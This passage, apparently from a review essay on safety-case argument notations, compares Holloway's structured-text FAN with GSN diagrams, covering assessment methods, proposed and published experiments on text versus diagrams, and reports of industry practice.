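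McCardel and colleagues suggest premises that argument might contain. In their aircraft example, the premises are that suitable staff carried out the analysis according to standard practice, that regulators endorsed the process, that the analysts had accurate details of the aircraft and its operation, and that they made accurate assumptions about how the crew would respond to danger. These extra premises would make the defeater less plausible, but McCardel and colleagues accept that such an analysis could still miss something.

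FAN has no way to mark whether anyone has answered a defeater. In another of Holloway's examples, a father is deciding whether a student called Tim can safely drive his son to a game. One premise is that Tim has a driver's license, and the defeater is that the license is fake. The defeater is left unanswered, but the argument is still valid FAN.

Support for counter-arguments has also become less distinctive since 2020. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) includes "dialectic", the part of GSN for showing challenges to an argument.

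### Assessing an argument step by step

Holloway and Wasson's method starts by assessing each atomic argument separately. The assessor asks whether the syntax is proper, whether the premises are acceptable, whether the reasoning is acceptable, and whether the argument justifies accepting the conclusion.

An acceptable premise is relevant and believable. A relevant premise makes the conclusion at least a little more likely to be believed. A premise is believable if it is common knowledge or accepted in the field, if a suitable document establishes it, if everyone involved agrees to assume it, or if another argument supports it. While the author is still building the argument, the assessor can also accept a premise that will be supported later. Reasoning must also be relevant and consistent with current knowledge. Reasoning that was once acceptable may stop being so if, for example, an accident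 shows that engineers were wrong to dismiss an interaction between systems.

The last question depends on how much confidence the decision requires. In Holloway and Wasson's example, Jeremiah has picked a number from 1 to 20 as instructed, and the conclusion is that his number is below 12. If every number is equally likely, the probability is 11/20, or 55%. That meets the "more likely than not" standard used in American civil cases but falls far short of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

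To assess a compound argument, the assessor questions each atomic argument separately, provisionally accepting any premise that has its own supporting argument. When the assessor combines the results, every atomic argument must have passed, and every chain of support must end in premises that the audience believes. If an argument fails, the assessor removes its conclusion from the premises of other arguments and reassesses those arguments.

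Suppose an assessor of the control-system example discovers that the fault tree treats two linked failures as independent. The argument for H2 then fails. The hazard-list argument requires H2, so it fails too, and so does the top argument. The assessor should also recheck H3, because it relies on the same `<FTA>`. The software argument is unaffected.

Holloway and Wasson suggest using defeaters to judge confidence, but their rule seems to be reversed. They tell the assessor to reject an argument if a defeater's believability exceeds the required level of confidence. Suppose the assessor must be almost certain that a system is safe. A fifty-fifty chance that the analysts missed a hazard falls short of near-certainty, so under this rule it would not be grounds for rejecting the argument. Holloway and Wasson presumably mean that the assessor should reject an argument when a defeater leaves more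 doubt than the required level of confidence allows.

The method also predates the 2023 rules. One exercise contains an argument that flying is safer than driving, which uses the phrase "is justified by these premises". According to the model answer, the argument is unacceptable because it states no reasoning. FAN now allows arguments to leave their reasoning unstated. An assessor using the method today would have to drop that check or apply it only to arguments that claim to state their reasoning.

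When Holloway and Wasson published the method, they claimed only that it was ready for a trial, not that anyone had used it on a real project. They then applied it to a hypothetical drone subsystem that uses machine learning to choose manoeuvres for avoiding collisions. They aimed to show that the subsystem had three "Overarching Properties", which a group of aviation specialists had proposed as a basis for approving aircraft systems. Roughly, the specification must capture what people want, the system must meet the specification, and anything extra in the system must do no unacceptable harm.

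Two of the eight atomic arguments in their longest exercise fail. One is that the specification covers all foreseeable operating conditions because it covers those of an earlier subsystem. The assessor objects that nothing connects the old conditions to the new ones. When Holloway reused the example in 2023, he added the premise that both subsystems have the same operating conditions. That premise may not be true, but an assessor now knows to check it.

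### Tools and reported use

Holloway thinks software tools matter much less than getting the ideas right. He writes that people can use FAN effectively with ordinary text editors and version control, and he has no current plans to automate checks on meaning. Wasson and Holloway likewise advise beginners to work by hand on small arguments. They warn that tools make it easier to produce large structures that look like arguments but contain no reasoning. In their experience, people can't follow a compound argument with more than tens, or perhaps a few hundred, atomic arguments.

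They still draw a diagram, however, once their own example has grown to a handful of arguments. It has sixteen boxes joined by arrows that show how the pieces depend on each other. The boxes contain only conclusions, and the reasoning and bindings stay in the text. This division is sensible, and it suggests that even committed users of a text notation may want a picture for the overview.

In 2023 Holloway said he knew of at least five organisations using FAN internally, but he did not name them because their work was proprietary. He also cites three publications. Two come from projects he had some part in: the drone example and a 2023 conference paper by Daw and Beecher on aerospace certification. The third, by Ibrahim and colleagues, describes independent academic work on approving software tools.

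Holloway says these uses were successful and revealed no faults that required changing the notation. He designed the notation himself, and he does not report how many errors the users caught or whether they would have done as well with GSN.

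## What is known about whether notation matters

Holloway ended his 2008 paper with questions that any evaluation of a notation would have to consider. He asked whether it is worse for an argument to leave people unconvinced that a safe system is safe or to convince them that an unsafe system is safe. He asked whether it matters most to write the argument, read it, check it by hand, check it by computer or keep it up to date. He also asked who will read the argument, how many of those readers prefer words to pictures, and what a notation that mainly suits one of these groups offers the other.

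The answer to the first question affects what an experiment should measure. Rejecting a safe system wastes time and money, but accepting an unsafe one can kill people. A notation that made every argument more persuasive would lead readers to reject fewer safe systems and accept more unsafe ones, so asking them which version they found more convincing isn't enough.

Holloway thought it would be very difficult to design an experiment that took all these questions into account, which probably explained why nobody seemed to have run one. He still predicted that safety engineers would eventually settle on some form of text as their main way to create, analyse and manipulate safety cases, with diagrams having only an auxiliary role. He called this an opinion and supported it only with the history of argument in law and philosophy.

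### The experiment proposed in 2017

Heavner and Holloway sketched an experiment to compare a graphical notation with their monograph and table. Each assessor would judge an argument in one notation and answer questions about it. The assessor would then do the same for a different system in a second notation, and finally compare the two notations.

The experiment needs four systems, two known to be safe enough and two known to be unsafe. For each system, someone writes a compelling argument, which justifies its conclusion, and an unconvincing one, which doesn't. Each argument then appears in all three notations:

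4 systems × 2 arguments × 3 notations = 24 versions.

An assessor who starts with a compelling argument for one safe system must next get a compelling argument for the other safe system, and the same rule applies to the other combinations. The only choice left is which of the two remaining notations to use, so there are 24 × 2 = 48 possible sequences. Heavner and Holloway also want beginners, mid-level assessors and experienced ones, which makes 48 × 3 = 144 variations.

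With one assessor for each of the 144 variations, 48 people would start with each notation. That would be a respectable sample, but a third of the assessors would have to be experienced, and they may be hard to recruit. If 144 variations are too many, Heavner and Holloway suggest halving the number by using only compelling arguments. They regard a compelling argument for an unsafe system as the worst combination, because an assessor who accepts it approves something dangerous. The key test is therefore whether a notation helps assessors reject these arguments while still accepting compelling arguments for safe systems. The test has to include safe systems because an assessor who rejected everything would also reject every unsafe one.

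The difficulty with this test is that an assessor with nothing else to go on has no good reason to reject an argument that justifies its conclusion. In the control-system example, nothing in the argument would reveal that the fault tree treats two linked failures as independent. The experimenters would have to leave a clue for assessors to find, and the argument might then no longer count as compelling. The unconvincing arguments could be a better test, since a notation can only help readers notice a gap that is visible on the page, such as the missing reference to H1 in Holloway's proof.

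The design also doesn't sort assessors by whether they prefer words or pictures. It could show that tables work better than diagrams on average, but not whether diagrams work poorly for the readers Holloway was concerned about. Heavner and Holloway presented it as one of many possible designs. When Holloway revised FAN in 2023, he supported it with reports of use rather than results from such an experiment.

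### Hobbs on notation and bias

One experiment that did use safety arguments, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), tested whether notation influences the structure of the arguments people produce. A later company paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, but gives no numbers. Hobbs's explanation is that an analyst using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

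That explanation also applies to text, because a FAN author starts from the desired conclusion too and can leave out the defeaters. Hobbs's example suggests that the question engineers ask matters more than the notation. His employer, the software company BlackBerry QNX, prepared safety arguments for its operating system six times between 2010 and 2016, each time using both GSN and a Bayesian network, which represents the strength of support for each claim as a probability. For the 2018 version, the company kept GSN but asked engineers to list reasons the system might be unsafe, then tried to eliminate them. The engineers found more than twenty problems that the earlier arguments had missed.

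One problem involved an automatic check that programmers had to run on new code and whose results they had to publish for reviewers. Programmers had always said yes when asked whether they followed this process, but when asked whether they could think of a time they hadn't, some said that people didn't always publish new results after revising the code. The company had no comparison group, and a fresh look with the old method might also have found some of the twenty problems. But since the company used GSN both before and after, a change of notation can't explain the improvement.

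### Experiments with other kinds of document

Researchers have compared text and diagrams more thoroughly on documents other than safety arguments. The following four experiments used such documents, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety cases.

*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017) reports an experiment with 61 professionals who had an average of more than nine years' work experience. Each participant was randomly assigned a table or one of two diagrams, all describing the same security risks to an online bank. One diagram used icons to show each element's type, such as threat or vulnerability, and the other used plain boxes with the type written in words. Participants answered questions by listing items, such as the assets that a hacker or a system failure could affect. Precision is the share of listed items that were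 correct, and recall is the share of correct items that were listed.

| Notation | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diagram with word labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Diagram with icons | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The table did significantly better than the icon diagram on both precision and recall. It also beat the labelled diagram on recall, but Labunets and colleagues treated the two as equivalent on precision because their scores were so close. The labelled diagram's advantage over the icon diagram was less certain, and on recall it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If that advantage is real, it supports naming the parts of an argument in words, as structured prose does, though an engineer could get the same benefit by writing "claim" inside a GSN rectangle.

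Because of a serious error in the experiment, five of the twelve questions given to the diagram groups used the table's names for the elements. Labunets and colleagues discarded those questions for everyone, but the faulty questions had been mixed in with the others and may have confused the diagram groups while they answered the rest. Many people also dropped out, and the paper gives two different figures for how many started, 572 in the text and 109 in a table.

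The tasks also mostly involved finding and connecting items, which tables are good for. A safety assessor does some of this, for instance when looking for every claim that relies on the same fault tree. But none of the questions required judging whether the risk assessment was sound, which is the main thing an assessor has to decide.

*Comparing Three Notations for Defining Scenario-based Model Tests*, by Hoisl, Sobernig and Strembeck, is closer to FAN in its choice of notation. Twenty software professionals read tests for software designs in three forms. The first used English sentences that opened with "Given" for a precondition, "When" for an event and "Then" for the expected result. The second was a diagram of messages passing between parts of the software, and the third was program code. Participants had to work out whether particular changes to the design would make a test pass or fail.

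With the English form, participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 77% for the diagrams and 78.5% for the code. They were also faster, averaging about 54 minutes for all six tasks, compared with 82 for the diagrams and 73 for the code. Each group used each notation for two tasks, so differences in ability between the groups matter less. However, five participants complained that the print in the diagrams was too small, and Hoisl and colleagues report no significance tests. The result is encouraging for text with set phrases, and less so for Holloway's LISP style, although the code was much more complicated than his nested lists.

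Training seems to affect how much people get from diagrams. Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012), in *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, gave 196 students the same business processes as flow charts and as numbered steps in English, in random order. The students answered the same six multiple-choice questions after reading irrelevant background, again after the first notation, and again after the second. The change in score after each notation estimates what that notation added.

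The 155 students with training in process diagrams learned from either notation. The 41 without that training gained an average of 0.8 points from the text and 0.4 from the flow charts, and only the gain from text was statistically significant. But the difference between the two gains was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that text is better for untrained readers. It suggests, though, that a manager or mechanical engineer who has never studied GSN may get little from a diagram.

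Reading the flow charts after the text brought a further significant gain in both groups, whereas reading the text after the flow charts did not. Ottensooser and colleagues therefore recommend giving readers the text first and the diagram second. The results from their largest group, at Eindhoven, support this advice less than they suggest, because students there gained about 1.4 points from the flow charts alone, as much as others gained from the text and flow charts together.

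*An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017) compared diagrams with the original text of safety standards. Sixteen students had to identify requirements in excerpts from an aviation standard and a railway standard, using the text for one and a diagram for the other. Their average score, which combined precision and recall, was 17% higher with diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the sixteen disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. The experiment did not test text rewritten with numbered claims or set phrases, which might have done better than the original wording.

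These experiments don't show that either text or diagrams are better in general. The forms of text that did well had a table's columns, numbered steps or fixed opening words, so the experiments support Holloway's structured forms more than ordinary paragraphs. Labunets and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on finding hazards and threats, in which text helped people find problems with a system's functions and with users' behaviour, while diagrams helped them find problems in the system's internal workings. If the same is true of safety arguments, the better notation may depend on which flaw the assessor needs to find.

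### Preference and understanding

Holloway's objection to GSN concerned people who prefer words. Average scores can't settle it because they don't show whether those people understand an argument better in words.

Psychologists have studied a similar question in education. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the evidence on whether students learn more when teaching matches their preferred style. It argued that a proper experiment must sort students by style, randomly assign them to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The theory holds only if the method that works best for one group is not the best for another. If everyone does better with pictures, there is no reason to match the teaching to the student. The review found very few studies that met this standard, and several of those contradicted the theory.

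This weakens the inference from "unappealing" to "confusing", which Holloway's safety concern depends on. It doesn't refute him, since he didn't rely on any theory of learning styles.

In the survey by Ottensooser and colleagues, students who said they were comfortable with flow charts learned no more from them than students who said they weren't, and the same was true of the written steps. Students who often worked with flow charts did learn more from them. For readers like these students, practice may help more than a new notation.

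Another result fits Holloway's view better. Students who had read the most fiction in the past year gained more from the text than other students did, and less from the flow charts. So some people may do better with words, even if asking what they are comfortable with is a poor way to identify them. Ottensooser and colleagues found this while looking through several possible predictors, not by testing a hypothesis stated in advance, so someone would need to replicate it before designing safety cases around it.

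### What engineers do in practice

Eleven of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* had used both structured notations and narrative text, though not necessarily in the same safety case. Six had used only structured notations. Many spoke well of them, including one who described using an assurance case to connect safety information that had been spread over hundreds of pages. Four criticized the notations.

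The interviewers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the industry as a whole. They asked about confidence and did not compare notations, and participants who had used a notation did not necessarily prefer it. Twelve participants said that they or their organisations prepared assurance cases to comply with standards, regulations or contracts, which may leave an engineer little choice of format. All 19 relied on other people to review their work, so a notation that made reviewers even slightly better at finding flaws would be valuable.

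Some of the worst failures of safety cases have little to do with the choice between text and diagrams. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the British government published an independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave (2017), who wrote the review, later said in a speech that the aircraft's safety case had missed obvious risks while producing a large amount of paperwork to show that the aircraft was safe. The failings he listed in the military safety-case system included bureaucratic length, obscure language, losing sight of the main issues among the details, and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft.

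A safety case can be too long or obscure in any notation, including a diagram with hundreds of boxes. The SCSC says a GSN argument should be "as big as it needs to be", because a complex system needs complex reasoning. That is reasonable, but an assessor still has to be able to follow the argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) starts from the premise that substantial improvement doesn't require new notations or tools. It warns that people who treat a safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after the fact and then not use it. If somebody does read such a case, rewriting it in FAN might make its weaknesses easier to find.

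Many engineers combine text and diagrams. Emmet and Cleland (2002), in *Graphical Notations, Narratives and Persuasion*, describe a program from the firm Adelard that attaches a text document to every box in a diagram. The diagram shows how the claims and evidence connect, and readers open a box for the detailed explanation. Emmet and Cleland share Kelly's doubts about long narrative but argue that a diagram alone lacks the "meat" readers need to judge whether the argument is sound.

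They worked for Adelard, which sells the program, and they report experience rather than measurements, though some of that experience is useful. Engineers who transferred written arguments into the program often found weaknesses in them. They also soon built diagrams with several hundred boxes, and Adelard had to add ways to display one part at a time. Adding text doesn't solve the problem of size, and it creates a risk that the explanation in a box will contradict the statement on it.

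The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* instead advises that diagrams should need little supporting documentation beyond references, assumptions and justifications. This keeps an argument compact but leaves little room to explain why a fault tree deserves trust. Emmet and Cleland's approach seems more useful to Holloway's readers, who could read mainly the text and use the diagram for an overview.

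Language models could bring Holloway's forecast closer to being true because they read and write text easily. Researchers have used them to write safety arguments in structured prose, and in 2025 Yu and colleagues studied them as reviewers of assurance cases. If this becomes normal practice, engineers may create and analyse arguments as text and use diagrams mainly for display, much as Holloway predicted. That hadn't happened by 2026, when *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* described graphical notations as the most widely used. Even if it does happen, the reason may be that text is convenient for software, which wouldn't show whether people who prefer words find it easier to spot a flaw in a safety argument.
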